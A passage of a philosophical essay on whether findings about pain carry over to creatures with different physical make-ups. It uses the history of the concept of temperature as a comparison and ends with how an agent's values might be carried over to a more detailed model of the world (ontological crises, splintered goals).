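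Physics may also have a projectible property with different realizers. Hartry Field's example is rigidity. Different forces hold glass and ice together, yet the same laws of mechanics apply to rigid bodies made of either. Block answers on Kim's behalf that those laws are about ideal rigidity, which means that the distances between a body's parts stay the same. On this view, glass and ice both have that geometrical property, and the forces matter only in determining when each stops being rigid. McClamrock thinks jade is a "degenerate case" and that psychology should take its models from sciences that are already successful, such as genetics and computer science.

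### Fodor's reply

Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that jade really is a disjunction, whereas pain is one property with many realizers, and that a property with many realizers can be projectible. The list for jade is closed, since only jadeite and nephrite could be jade. Glass treated until it looked and behaved like jade would still be glass. Pain has an open list of possible realizers, because something made of silicon could be in pain even if nothing made of silicon ever has been.

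Block doubts that this helps. He thinks we might well accept a newly discovered stone with all of jade's familiar properties as a third type of jade. More importantly, an open list gives us less reason to expect uniformity than a closed one. If two minerals are too different for us to infer one's colour from the other's, it is hard to see why we could make such inferences across an open list.

Fodor also argued from scientific method, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Pain causes anxiety" covers every creature in pain, while "Nh or Nr or Nm or … causes anxiety" is an unfinished list and so a weaker claim. Scientists look for the strongest generalizations their evidence supports, so they should prefer the one about pain. The encyclopedia notes that Fodor recognized this as only advice about method, which does not rule out disjunctive laws. The advice also depends on the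 evidence supporting the broader claim, which Kim disputes. It is a good reason to test whether pain causes anxiety in the next Martian we study, but not much of a reason to expect that it does.

Fodor thought philosophers could not settle the matter by argument. Loewer quotes him as writing that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains".

### Why would different realizers behave alike?

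Fodor could not explain why such varied realizers should obey the same laws. David Papineau thinks there must be an explanation, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if Nh, Nr and Nm each caused anxiety while having nothing relevant in common. Either they share a physical feature that causes anxiety, in which case they are less varied than they seemed, or some process has brought together states that have this effect. Papineau's main candidate for that process is natural selection.

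Household smoke alarms are a simple example of this kind of explanation. Some use radioactive americium to keep a small current flowing, which smoke disturbs. Others shine a light, which smoke scatters onto a sensor. Yet both types usually chirp when the battery is low. The way they detect smoke doesn't explain this. Manufacturers added the chirp to both because a dead alarm that nobody notices is dangerous.

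Block made a similar point and later found that Papineau had anticipated parts of it. Besides selection, Block appeals to design and learning. Pens are alike in not dissolving in their own ink because they are designed that way, and teachers use different methods to give each generation of pupils the same understanding of fractions.

But Block thinks that selection and design alone produce mostly superficial similarities, since any structure that does the job is good enough. There are no deep scientific laws of pens, for example. His main reason for expecting deeper similarities is what he calls the Disney Principle, which holds that the laws of nature limit what can talk or think, unlike in Disney films, where teacups talk. When a task is demanding, only a few designs may work, so evolution is likely to arrive at one of them. The resulting similarities can go beyond anything selection favoured.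 An eye, for instance, has to bring light to a sensitive surface without scrambling the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough for that.

Nobody knows how tight such limits are for minds. Block guesses that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas can think, and calls this "a shot in the dark". He concludes that we do not know how right or wrong Kim is.

Block even questions the jade example. If jadeite and nephrite both count as jade partly because of how they look, and there are a limited number of ways for a stone to look like that, then finding a million green pieces of jadeite is at least a weak reason to expect nephrite to be green.

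### The disagreement in numbers

A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that researchers are 99 per cent sure that sharp, unpredictable pains cause anxiety in humans. Before considering the human evidence, they gave the same claim about aliens a probability of 0.5. Let r be the probability that aliens share whatever makes the claim true or false in humans. If they do share it, the human evidence applies to them in full and the researchers should be 99 per cent sure about aliens too. If they don't, the human evidence is irrelevant and the probability stays at 0.5. Their overall credence about aliens should then be

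0.99r + 0.5(1 − r).

The table also shows the result for researchers who are less sure about humans, or completely sure.

| r | Credence for aliens if 0.90 sure about humans | If 0.99 sure | If certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The top row is Kim's jade case. In the second row, r is so low that more human data hardly helps, and even certainty about humans leaves the researchers 60 per cent sure about aliens. To be 90 per cent sure about aliens when they are 99 per cent sure about humans, they need an r of about 0.82.

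Kim and his critics could both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about r, and Block argues that r differs from one finding to another, even when all the findings are about pain. So he rejects the question of whether pain is projectible as such. He thinks that whether something is a kind depends on the properties one wants to project, and is a matter of degree.

Block explains, following Donald Davidson, that even "grue" is projectible when paired with the right predicate. Suppose an "emerire" is an emerald if someone finds it before 2100, and otherwise a sapphire. Emeralds found before 2100 are green and sapphires are blue, so it is reasonable to expect the next emerire to be grue.

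### Findings that carry over and findings that don't

Some findings should have a high r. When an animal learns something about one object, it tends to apply the lesson to similar objects. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that this tendency falls off exponentially with psychological distance, so if it halves at one step away, it falls to a quarter at two. The pattern fits data ranging from pigeons' perception of colours to people's perception of Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build this pattern into a creature, given some simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. Block would expect the next evolved creature and a general-purpose artificial mind to show it too. He admits the finding is unusual, because a theorist could have reached it mostly by reasoning.

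Other findings should have a low r. During the Second World War, American airmen in unpressurized planes felt pain again from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic, because the low pressure made the air in their sinuses expand. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured this, since early humans did not fly. Some people who have lost a hand feel touches on the cheek as touches on the missing hand, because the two areas of cortex are next to each other and signals from the cheek area spread into the idle hand area. An alien wired differently would probably have neither quirk. Block doesn't put the chance at zero, since there may be only a few ways to build something that feels pain.

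It is harder to tell whether the finding about anxiety carries over. Block discusses a similar claim, that pain distracts us. Selection might favour this because a distracting pain makes people look for its cause. But it is equally plausible that selection wouldn't, because someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle should be thinking about the bear. People also shift their legs to relieve discomfort without noticing, so pain can have some of its useful effects without attention. A plausible story about selection is therefore weak evidence that a finding will carry over. Finding the same regularity in animals that evolved it separately would be better evidence.

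Copying can raise r even for quirks that nobody selected, which is why Millikan's historical kinds support so many generalizations. An upload of someone who has lost a hand would probably feel the missing hand when something touched its simulated cheek, as long as the emulation reproduced how idle areas of cortex respond to signals from their neighbours. But an emulation that reproduced only the connections and signals would contain nothing for ibuprofen to act on. How much copying raises r therefore depends on how detailed the copy is and which finding is in question.

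Researchers can also learn about r by testing the aliens. Suppose r starts at 0.2 for a group of six findings that all depend on the same mechanism, each with the probabilities used above. If the first finding holds in aliens, r rises to 0.33. If the first five hold, r rises to 0.88, and the researchers should be 93 per cent sure that the sixth will hold too. If the first finding fails, r falls to about 0.005. A drop that large would be unwarranted for a loose collection of findings, which might well depend on several mechanisms.

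### What the definition already contains

Some tests cannot raise r however often the aliens pass them. Millikan pointed out about Martians that whatever belongs to the definition of pain is true of any creature in pain. If guarding injuries is part of the definition, seeing aliens in pain guard theirs is no evidence that their pain is like ours in other ways. Similarly, we need no evidence to know that sleeping pills cause sleep. But if one sleeping drug turns out to cause cancer, we do need evidence to know whether a chemically different one does too. Block thinks the first result is a small reason to suspect the second drug, because causing sleep might itself lead to cancer.

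According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine make a related point about mass. A one-gram object can be made of almost anything, so having that mass has a vast number of realizers, yet it is projectible. Findings carry over if they concern something that is part of having that mass or follows from it by law. If a one-gram feather balances a one-gram coin on a scale, a one-gram pebble should too. But if every one-gram object we had weighed happened to be white, that would be no reason to expect the next one to be white.

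Kim notes in a footnote that some functionalists go further and define all mental states together, using a complete psychological theory. If the theory includes the claim that sharp pains cause anxiety, that claim is true of every creature that has pain in the theory's sense. A Martian that didn't become anxious would not be an exception, because its state would not count as pain. The definition guarantees the generalization, so we learn nothing new about the Martian by applying it.

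The woman with the particle description cares most that pain hurts, and the same choice affects this. If she counts only states that hurt as pain, she has to find out whether the alien is in pain. If she defines pain by its functional role, she can establish that the alien is in pain, but she still has to find out whether its pain hurts. Either way, she needs to know how likely it is that the alien shares whatever makes human pain unpleasant.

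Natural selection gives weaker evidence about whether injuries hurt than about how creatures behave. It favours creatures that guard their wounds, but this is evidence of pain only if pain causes the guarding or if evolution could hardly produce the guarding without it. The Disney Principle would apply here if there were few ways to build a creature that protects itself as flexibly as people do and all of them involved unpleasantness. The robot lawnmower backs away from stones, apparently without minding them, so any such limit would have to come from a much more demanding ability than recoiling.

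## How the concept of temperature was extended

It is hard to check whether anyone has extended the category of pain correctly, because we have no alien in pain to examine. Extensions of temperature are easier to check. Physicists have extended the concept from bathwater to starlight and atomic magnets, and their experiments and calculations show where this worked and where it caused problems.

The concept of temperature began with things people could touch. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that it is no older than the thermometer, which dates from the first decades of the 1600s. Before then, people had only a notion of how warm a thing feels, which depends on more than its temperature. A block of metal and a block of wood left outdoors on a winter night are at the same temperature, but the metal feels colder. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used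 an early thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels cooler in summer. People built the first thermometers to measure felt warmth, and by using them they discovered temperature, which is only one of the causes of felt warmth.

### Mean kinetic energy and its limits

In an ideal gas, whose molecules hardly affect one another, the mean kinetic energy of a molecule is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, this is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and at 600 K it is twice as much. Chua (2023), in *Classical Thermodynamics Beyond the Classical Domain*, points out that the formula comes from a distribution of molecular speeds that holds only for ideal gases. The formula therefore doesn't show that temperature in general is mean kinetic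 energy.

The formula relating temperature to mean kinetic energy fails for some ordinary solids. The carbon atoms in a diamond at room temperature have more than twice the kinetic energy it predicts, because in quantum mechanics an atom confined to a small space cannot come to rest, however cold it is. If temperature were mean kinetic energy, a diamond in a wooden drawer would be at over 600 K and should scorch the wood.

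The formula fits radiation even less well. The light inside a hot, empty oven consists of photons, which have no mass, so the usual expression for kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the speed, gives zero. Yet the light has a temperature. If the oven's temperature in kelvins doubles, its walls give off 16 times as much energy, and the wavelength at which they glow most strongly halves.

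A collection of spins can have a temperature even if the spins don't move. A spin here is a tiny magnet, such as an atomic nucleus, that can point either way along a magnetic field. One direction has more energy than the other, and the temperature depends on how many spins point each way.

In the 1980s the philosophers Berent Enç, Patricia Churchland and Paul Churchland used such cases to defend reduction. They argued that temperature is one thing in a gas, another in a solid and another in radiation, yet nobody takes this to show that temperature is not physical, so different realizers for pain are no obstacle to reducing pain. This is close to Kim's proposal of a separate bridge law for each type of structure. It is also open to Block's complaint about dogs and people, since it doesn't explain what makes all these things temperature, although physicists do have an answer to that question.

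### What the cases have in common

Two bodies are in thermal equilibrium if no heat flows between them when they touch. By the zeroth law of thermodynamics, if A is in equilibrium with B, and B with C, then A is in equilibrium with C. This makes "in thermal equilibrium with" an equivalence relation, like "has the same chances as" in causal feature learning. Temperature began as a label for the resulting classes. A physicist can therefore measure the temperature of the light in an oven by putting a thermometer inside and waiting for the reading to settle, without first deciding what it means for light to have a temperature.

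The zeroth law doesn't explain why bodies with so little in common fall into such tidy classes. The explanation involves entropy, which is k times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements open to a body. Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, derive the explanation by letting two bodies exchange energy and counting the arrangements of the pair. Suppose that gaining a unit of energy would multiply A's number of arrangements by 1.5, while losing that unit would divide B's number by 1.2. Moving the unit from B to A would then give the pair 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as many arrangements. If all arrangements with the same total energy are equally likely, energy will tend to move from B to A until the two factors are equal.

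What the bodies share at equilibrium is therefore the rate at which entropy rises with energy. Physicists write this rate as 1/T:

1/T = dS/dE

where S is entropy and E is energy. The body whose arrangements multiply fastest with extra energy has the highest 1/T, so it is the coldest, and it gains energy from the others.

This rule reproduces the old formula for gases. The number of arrangements of N molecules in a box grows very nearly as E raised to the power 3N/2, so the entropy is (3N/2)k times the logarithm of E, plus a constant. Setting its slope, 3Nk/(2E), equal to 1/T gives E/N = (3/2)kT, the mean kinetic energy. For spins, the same rule gives a ratio of high-energy to low-energy spins of exp(−e/kT), where e is the energy difference between the two directions. Planck's theory of radiation also fits the rule.

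Enç and the Churchlands were therefore right that each domain has its own formula. But one rule produces every formula from the domain's energies and arrangements, so it is misleading to say that temperature is a different thing in each domain. Norsen argues that temperature remained the same concept throughout. The new definition explained why the earlier ones had worked and covered cases that the kinetic definition could not.

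Other ways of measuring temperature agreed too. In an ideal heat engine, the heat drawn from the hot reservoir and the heat passed to the cold one are in the same ratio as the two temperatures. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this ratio to define a scale that didn't depend on mercury, air or any other substance. According to Chua, physicists later found that a constant-volume air thermometer differed from this scale by only about 0.6 degrees at 1,000°C. Chua calls this agreement between independent procedures "consilience" and takes it as the reason to believe they all measure the same thing.

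If the woman with the particle description valued temperature, the rule would give her a principled set of physical states. Temperature also shows that a category can have a unifying rule even after the first proposed physical definition has failed, though nobody has found a comparable rule for pain.

### Ten spins and two temperatures

The rule depends on what one counts as the number of arrangements, and physicists have two ways of counting. The Boltzmann entropy uses the arrangements at the body's present energy. The Gibbs entropy uses all the arrangements with that energy or less. (The names are a little unfair to history, since Gibbs discussed both.)

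A system of ten spins shows the difference. Each spin has energy 0 when it points down and e when it points up, so the total energy with n spins up is n × e. The Boltzmann count is the number of ways to have n of the ten up, C(10,n), which is 1, 10, 45, 120, 210, 252, 210, 120, 45, 10, 1 for n from 0 to 10. The running sums are 1, 11, 56, 176, 386, 638, 848, 968, 1,013, 1,023, 1,024. With either count, the temperature for the step from n to n + 1 is e/k divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the count grows. From 3 to 4, the Boltzmann count grows by a factor of 210/120 = 1.75, whose logarithm is 0.56, so T is about 1.8 e/k.

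| Spins up | Boltzmann temperature (e/k) | Gibbs temperature (e/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 to 5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 to 6 | −5.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 to 8 | −1.0 | 22.0 |

The two definitions disagree in the top row because the number of spins is small. With a thousand spins, 300 of them up, the two temperatures for the next step are 1.185 and 1.180 e/k. For a cup of tea the difference is far too small to measure, so physicists could go a long time without choosing between the definitions.

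Adding more spins does not make the two temperatures agree in the bottom rows. Past the halfway point, there are fewer arrangements at each higher energy, so the Boltzmann entropy falls and the Boltzmann temperature is negative. The Gibbs entropy uses the running sum of arrangements, which can only rise, so the Gibbs temperature is always positive. With 700 of a thousand spins up, the Boltzmann temperature is about −1.2 e/k and the Gibbs temperature is more than 10³⁷ e/k.

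### Are there temperatures below zero?

Edward Purcell and Robert Pound reported a negative temperature in 1951 for nuclear spins, most of which they had put into the higher-energy direction. A body at a negative temperature is hotter than any body at a positive temperature, because heat flows from the first to the second. The numbers are in an odd order because temperature is defined as T. On a scale of −1/T, the four Boltzmann entries in the table become −0.56, −0.18, 0.18 and 0.98, which rise as the spins gain energy.

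Braun, Ronzheimer and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Absolute Temperature for Motional Degrees of Freedom*, also produced a negative temperature, but in moving atoms. This is harder, because a negative temperature requires a maximum energy and an atom in free space can always go faster. They used about 110,000 very cold potassium atoms in a lattice made of laser light, which can limit an atom's kinetic energy. The potential and interaction energies needed upper limits too, so they deepened the lattice until the atoms were locked in place, switched the repulsion between the atoms to attraction, reversed the trap so that it pushed outwards, and then made the lattice shallow again. The atoms settled near the maximum kinetic energy, and their orderly pattern lasted for more than 600 milliseconds. An ordinary Bose-Einstein distribution with a negative temperature fitted the occupation of the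 energy levels well.

In response to the experiment, Dunkel and Hilbert argued in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013; a version appeared in *Nature Physics* in 2014) that negative temperatures come from using the wrong entropy. Their main test is whether an entropy gives the right values for mechanical quantities such as pressure. For example, the energy E of a quantum particle in a one-dimensional box of length L falls as the box gets longer, so the particle pushes outwards on the walls with a force of 2E/L. The Gibbs entropy gives this value, but the Boltzmann entropy gives −2E/L, which would mean that the particle pulls the walls inwards. Dunkel and Hilbert proved that the Gibbs entropy always passes this test. They accepted that Braun and colleagues had measured something real, but argued that it was an effective temperature of the single atoms and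 not the thermodynamic temperature of the gas.

Frenkel and Warren reply that the Gibbs temperature has a more basic fault, because two bodies at the same Gibbs temperature need not be in equilibrium. Between 7 and 8 up, the ten spins have a Gibbs temperature of 22 e/k, so no heat should flow if they touch a large quantity of ordinary gas at 22 e/k. But in equilibrium with that gas, the fraction of spins pointing up is 1 / (1 + exp(1/22)), or about 0.49, so on average just under five of the ten will be up. The spins therefore lose more than two units of energy to the gas. Their Boltzmann temperature of −1.0 e/k correctly implies that they are hotter than the gas.

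Frenkel and Warren prove that the Boltzmann entropy passes Dunkel and Hilbert's test in the limit of very large systems. They don't defend it for a single particle, because they don't expect thermodynamics to apply to one. They also accept that an engine can have an efficiency above 100 per cent. Suppose an ideal engine takes 1 joule from a reservoir at −100 K and has a second reservoir at 300 K. To keep its entropy balanced, it must also take 3 joules from the second reservoir, and it turns all 4 into work. Efficiency is usually defined as the work divided by the heat from the hot reservoir, here the one at −100 K, so this engine's efficiency is 400 per cent. It isn't a perpetual motion machine, because preparing the reservoir at −100 K takes energy.

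Schneider, Mandt and colleagues (2014), who included some of the experimenters, add in *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"* that the Gibbs count depends on low-energy states that an isolated system cannot reach. One could equally well count from the highest energy down, which always gives a negative temperature, about −0.9 e/k for the step from 7 to 8 spins. They concede that the Gibbs definition has advantages for small isolated systems.

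Hilbert, Hänggi and Dunkel (2014), in *Thermodynamic laws in isolated systems*, maintain that among the entropies they compare, only the Gibbs entropy satisfies the zeroth, first and second laws exactly for a broad class of systems. This claim depends heavily on how the laws are worded. Hänggi, Hilbert and Dunkel (2015), in *Meaning of temperature in different thermostatistical ensembles*, reject the version of the zeroth law in which isolated bodies at equal temperatures exchange no heat on contact. Some systems have the same temperature at two different energies, on either definition, so temperature alone cannot always predict which way heat will flow. The second law they use compares the entropies of two bodies, A and B, before and after contact. The Gibbs entropy obeys it because any arrangement of A with at most its original energy, combined with any such arrangement of B, is an arrangement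 of the pair with at most the original total. The pair's count is therefore never smaller than the product of the two separate counts.

Both sides calculate correctly and can predict what the spins will do in contact with the gas, but they disagree about which role should define temperature. For large systems, the Boltzmann definition seems better because it predicts the flow of heat in the cases that Frenkel and Warren discuss and also passes the pressure test. For a few isolated particles, the case for the Gibbs definition is stronger, since it gives the mechanical quantities exactly and equal temperatures guarantee little under either definition.

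### The temperature of a moving body

A second disagreement between procedures for determining temperature arises at very high speeds. Chua takes four procedures that agree for a body at rest and applies them to a body in motion. Suppose a body is at 300 K by a thermometer moving with it, and passes an observer at 60 per cent of the speed of light. The relativistic factor γ is 1.25 at that speed.

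If a body moves at 60% of the speed of light and a thermometer travelling with it reads 300 K, defining its temperature by a heat engine gives two other answers. Heat has mass, so adding heat to the body also adds momentum, and something has to push the body to keep its speed constant. Planck and the young Einstein counted the push as work, which makes the moving body cooler, at 300/1.25 = 240 K. Heinrich Ott and the older Einstein thought no such work was needed, which makes it hotter, at 300 × 1.25 = 375 K. Kinetic theory doesn't determine which temperature is right, because the physicist Radu Balescu showed that rescaling the distribution of molecular energies can give any of the three. Radiation gives no single temperature, since the body looks hotter from in front than from behind.

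Chua concludes that the classical concept of temperature breaks down here. In Chua's view, physicists could either stop talking about the temperature of moving bodies, as they gave up absolute simultaneity, or keep several notions of temperature and say which one they mean. The philosopher David Malament similarly found that two criteria for rotation that agree in classical physics can give different results in general relativity.

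Wallace (2023), in *On relativistic thermodynamics*, thinks that nothing has broken down. In standard thermodynamics, temperature is the rate at which energy changes with entropy when every other conserved quantity stays fixed. Momentum is a conserved quantity, so the answer is 240 K, as Planck said. The other numbers are correct answers to other questions. If energy reaches the body at velocity u while the body moves at velocity v, with speeds in units of the speed of light, the relevant "generalized temperature" is

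T(u) = (rest temperature) / (γ(1 − u·v))

Energy that arrives without momentum has u = 0, which gives 240 K. Energy that moves with the body has u = v, which gives 300 / (1.25 × 0.64) = 375 K. The formula gives 600 K for light moving in the same direction as the body and 150 K for light moving in the opposite direction.

Wallace's formula is an advance because it shows what each number is useful for. It also solves the old puzzle of how two bodies passing each other can each be colder than the other. When one observer measures a transfer of pure energy, the other measures a transfer of energy and momentum, so they are not comparing the same exchange. But Wallace admits that temperature in the strict sense has limited practical use here, for much the same reason. Astronomers usually mean the temperature a body has in its own rest frame. So the standard definition settles which number is "the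 temperature", but that isn't necessarily the number anyone needs. Chua has since turned to pressure, in *Putting Pressure Under Pressure* (2026).

In a gravitational field, the temperature that a local thermometer measures is not equal throughout a system in equilibrium. Chua and Callender (2025) discuss this effect in *The Toll of the Tolman Effect*. Einstein derived it in 1912, years before Richard Tolman's better-known version. Heat has weight, so a tall column of gas in complete equilibrium is slightly warmer at the bottom. For a column a kilometre high on Earth, at about 300 K, the difference is about 30 trillionths of a kelvin. Nobody can extract work from this difference, because any rod that connects top and bottom develops the same one.

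Physicists can then define temperature as what a thermometer reads at each height, so that parts of the column can be in equilibrium at different temperatures. Or they can multiply each reading by a factor for gravity. The result is the same throughout the column and determines which way heat flows, but no local thermometer shows it. Einstein called the first the "pocket" temperature and the second the "true" one. Chua and Callender find virtues in both, and in a third that applies only at a point, and conclude that classical temperature has no single natural successor in general relativity.

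### When the roles of a concept separate

Temperature has several roles. Thermometers measure it, bodies in equilibrium share it, and it determines how heat flows, how much work an engine can do and what colour a hot body glows. While these roles agreed, physicists could use any one of them to extend the concept to a new domain and get the same answer. They did not have to decide, for example, whether the light in an oven had a temperature, or what it was. For inverted spins, moving bodies and columns under gravity, the roles gave different answers, and physicists had to choose which role to keep.

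Someone who knows why she cares about temperature can usually choose between its definitions. A technician who wants to know whether a large collection of inverted spins will heat the gas around it can use the Boltzmann temperature. An astronomer who wants to predict the colour of a star rushing towards Earth needs the radiation temperature. Neither has to settle what temperature really is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, uses heat as an example of something people can still value after learning what it consists of.

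Asymbolia suggests that the features of pain can also occur separately. Like the technician, the woman who wants less pain knows why she cares. If an alien is in a state that makes it guard its wounds but doesn't hurt, she can let others decide whether to call that state pain, much as the technician can let physicists decide how to use the word "temperature".

The comparison fails at one point. If Dunkel and Hilbert, and Frenkel and Warren, all dropped the word "temperature", they would disagree only about which quantity is more useful, because they already agree on how many spins are up and where the energy will go. The woman and a sceptic about alien pain might still disagree about whether the alien's wound hurts, even if they dropped the word "pain" and agreed on every movement the alien makes and every signal inside it.

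## Carrying a value over to a more detailed model of the world

The woman with the particle description can state her goal only in her old vocabulary. Let U be her utility function, which assigns each state in the old description a number for how much she wants it, say −1 for pain and 0 for no pain. If φ maps new states to old ones, she can value a new state by translating it into an old one and looking up its number. Her new utility function is then U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". A particle configuration that φ maps to "pain" gets −1.

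The formula works with any map φ, including one that sends anvils to "pain", so the difficulty lies in choosing φ. De Blanc (2011) named this problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent has such a crisis when it replaces the model of the world in which its goal was defined. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's perceptions would avoid the crisis, since these stay the same when the model changes, but de Blanc rejects this because perceptions are only a proxy for what we care about. The woman, for example, could meet the goal of never seeing anyone in pain by staying at home.

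### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc's models work like Putnam's machine tables, with the agent's actions as inputs and its perceptions as outputs. He wants φ to depend only on this structure, regardless of the states' names, and to be close to a one-to-one match if the two models are nearly alike.

De Blanc therefore looks for two maps, φ from the new model to the old and another from the old to the new, that let each model simulate the other. Suppose we translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for predictions about what the agent will see. He adds up all the mismatches and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

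In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. Different runs got stuck at different solutions, and the best of ten gave the map below. Each row shows how the map translates a goal that was worth 1 in one old cell and 0 in the others.

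| Old goal | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal "right end" carries over intact, as de Blanc hoped, but the goal "third cell" does not. An agent with that goal would now most want to be in the fourth cell, and would value the middle cell about half as much. The old third cell was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, and no cell of the longer corridor is both. The criterion preserved the distance from the right end, so someone who liked the third cell because it was two steps from a door on the left would now be heading for the wrong cell.

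The 0.496 is also odd. The agent knows it is in the middle cell, so the number doesn't reflect uncertainty about its location. Yet the agent would now prefer the middle cell for certain to a 40 per cent chance of the fourth, and its original goal doesn't settle that choice.

The ends carry over because the agent can see them, whereas the interior cells look alike and differ only in their distance from the ends. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true of the ends, but an agent that starts in the middle cell of five has only a 0.276 chance of being there after the round trip. Pain is more like an interior cell, because the woman cannot directly sense whether an octopus is in pain.

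De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also rests on the functionalist assumption that only structure matters. If two states played exactly the same role and only one was painful, his criterion could not distinguish them.

### The furred red cube

To carry a value over to a more detailed model, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from the situations the old model already covered. He treats a model as a set of features, a range of situations in which it applies, and probabilities for predicting one feature from another. A refinement covers the same situations at least as well, often by adding features. For example, the ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and amount. Van der Waals's more accurate law also accounts for the space the molecules occupy. The map from the refined model to the old one drops the added feature,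 so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen under the same conditions both become "a litre of gas".

This fixes the value of everything the old model covered. But the refined model may also cover situations the old one could not represent, and their value is still undetermined.

Armstrong illustrates this with Yudkowsky's example of a factory that handles two sorts of object. "Rubes" are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night, and "bleggs" are blue, furred eggs that glow. Suppose the old model had only colour and texture, and the goal was to have as many red objects as possible. Once the model includes shape and glow, the goal could be to maximise the number of red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, or any weighted sum of the four whose weights add up to 1. All these rules give a rube 1 and a blegg 0. One rule that Armstrong considers gives redness a weight of −1, being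 a cube a weight of 1, and smoothness and darkness 0.5 each, and it still scores ordinary rubes and bleggs correctly.

The next object is a furred red cube that is dark, like a rube. A rule that counts red objects scores it 1, a rule that counts smooth objects scores it 0, and a rule that weights all four features equally scores it 0.75. Armstrong says that a goal has "splintered" when the natural ways to extend it disagree like this.

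Without the word "natural", every goal would splinter immediately, because one possible extension is "count red objects, except this one", a rule of the same sort as "grue". Armstrong relies on simplicity to exclude such rules, but admits that what counts as simple depends on the features. For instance, it matters a great deal whether a new feature is temperature or distance from the standard temperature.

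He advises caution where the natural extensions disagree, and more caution the more they disagree. An AI system that follows this advice could act freely on ordinary rubes and ask a person about the furred one. Asking can help when people know what they want and haven't said it, but sometimes their concept doesn't yet cover the case. Honour probably seemed like one thing to people who lived by it, and it has since split into reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and more. If Homer had programmed a machine to increase people's honour, it could have questioned him for years without learning which of these he meant. Armstrong thinks that extending such a concept is partly a choice, although some choices are plainly bad, such as counting a statue of a happy person as happy.

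Armstrong also warns that extending a concept in small natural steps can hide a disagreement. Suppose the woman first describes creatures only by how they behave, and learns what pain is from people and dogs. She then meets a robot that guards its damaged arm, and the only natural verdict in her vocabulary is that it is in pain. Later she adds nerve cells to her description, and the robot has none. If she extends her latest concept of pain, it already includes the robot, so the robot's pain doesn't seem to be in doubt. If she goes back to the people and dogs, behaviour and nerve cells always went together in them, so it is equally natural to define pain by either one, but the two definitions give different verdicts on the robot. Armstrong recommends going back to the original cases.

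### Splitting a kind and splitting a goal

Kim also splits categories when a finer description becomes available. He divides pain wherever its realizers differ in their causal powers, while Armstrong divides a goal only where reasonable extensions of it lead to different verdicts.

Suppose the woman has always counted both Alexander and Madeleine as being in pain, and then learns that his pains are C-fibre firings and hers are Q-fibre firings. Kim would say that she has been dealing with two kinds, but her goal has not splintered over either person. The rule "C-fibre firing" wrongly excludes Madeleine, and the remaining rules, such as the functional role or "C-fibres or Q-fibres", count both people as being in pain. The goal would splinter over a third person with a third type of fibre, because those rules could then give different answers.

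Davidson and Swampman are physically alike, so their pains have the same realizer and Kim's principle gives no reason to separate them. But a rule that mentions history and one that doesn't will still classify Swampman differently.

Armstrong's test is more useful for someone with a goal, because it picks out the cases she has to decide and leaves out physical differences that don't affect anything she wants. It does not settle those cases, and it can only compare rules that can be stated using the features in her refined description. If that description omits whatever makes pain hurt, the rules may all give the same wrong answer about the robot.

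### When warmth turns out to be motion

Yudkowsky worries more that people will give up on a value than that they will fail to translate it into the new model. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, as they value their friends' happiness. Scientists then discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy. When people picture particles bumping into one another, they feel nothing, and some conclude in despair that nothing was ever really warm.

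Yudkowsky points out that it is a value judgement to conclude that only the basic ingredients of the universe are worth wanting. This doesn't follow from the fact that heat is not one of them. He proposes that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X.

Consistency alone does not require carrying the value over, since someone who stops caring about warmth is as coherent as someone who values the moving particles. Yudkowsky's argument is for people who haven't settled on either view, and it relies on their finding it strange to end up wanting nothing. He also suggests they ask what they would value if they had always known what heat was and nobody had told them to panic about it.

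The default is a convincing answer to despair, but it carries over any mistake in the theory of what X consists of. People who had replaced warmth with kinetic energy, for example, would have valued a cold diamond as if it were hot, because its atoms still have a lot of kinetic energy. The default implies that pain will still matter once the woman knows what it consists of, but she cannot apply the default without φ.

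Yudkowsky's harder case is a category that turns out to be two things. Suppose people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, warmth, and then learned how different they are. By default they would go on valuing both, but the discovery might change how they feel, so that they still want fires but lose interest in chili. The case is like that of jade, which turned out to be two minerals, except that here the category is one people value, and learning that it contains two kinds does not settle whether they should want both.

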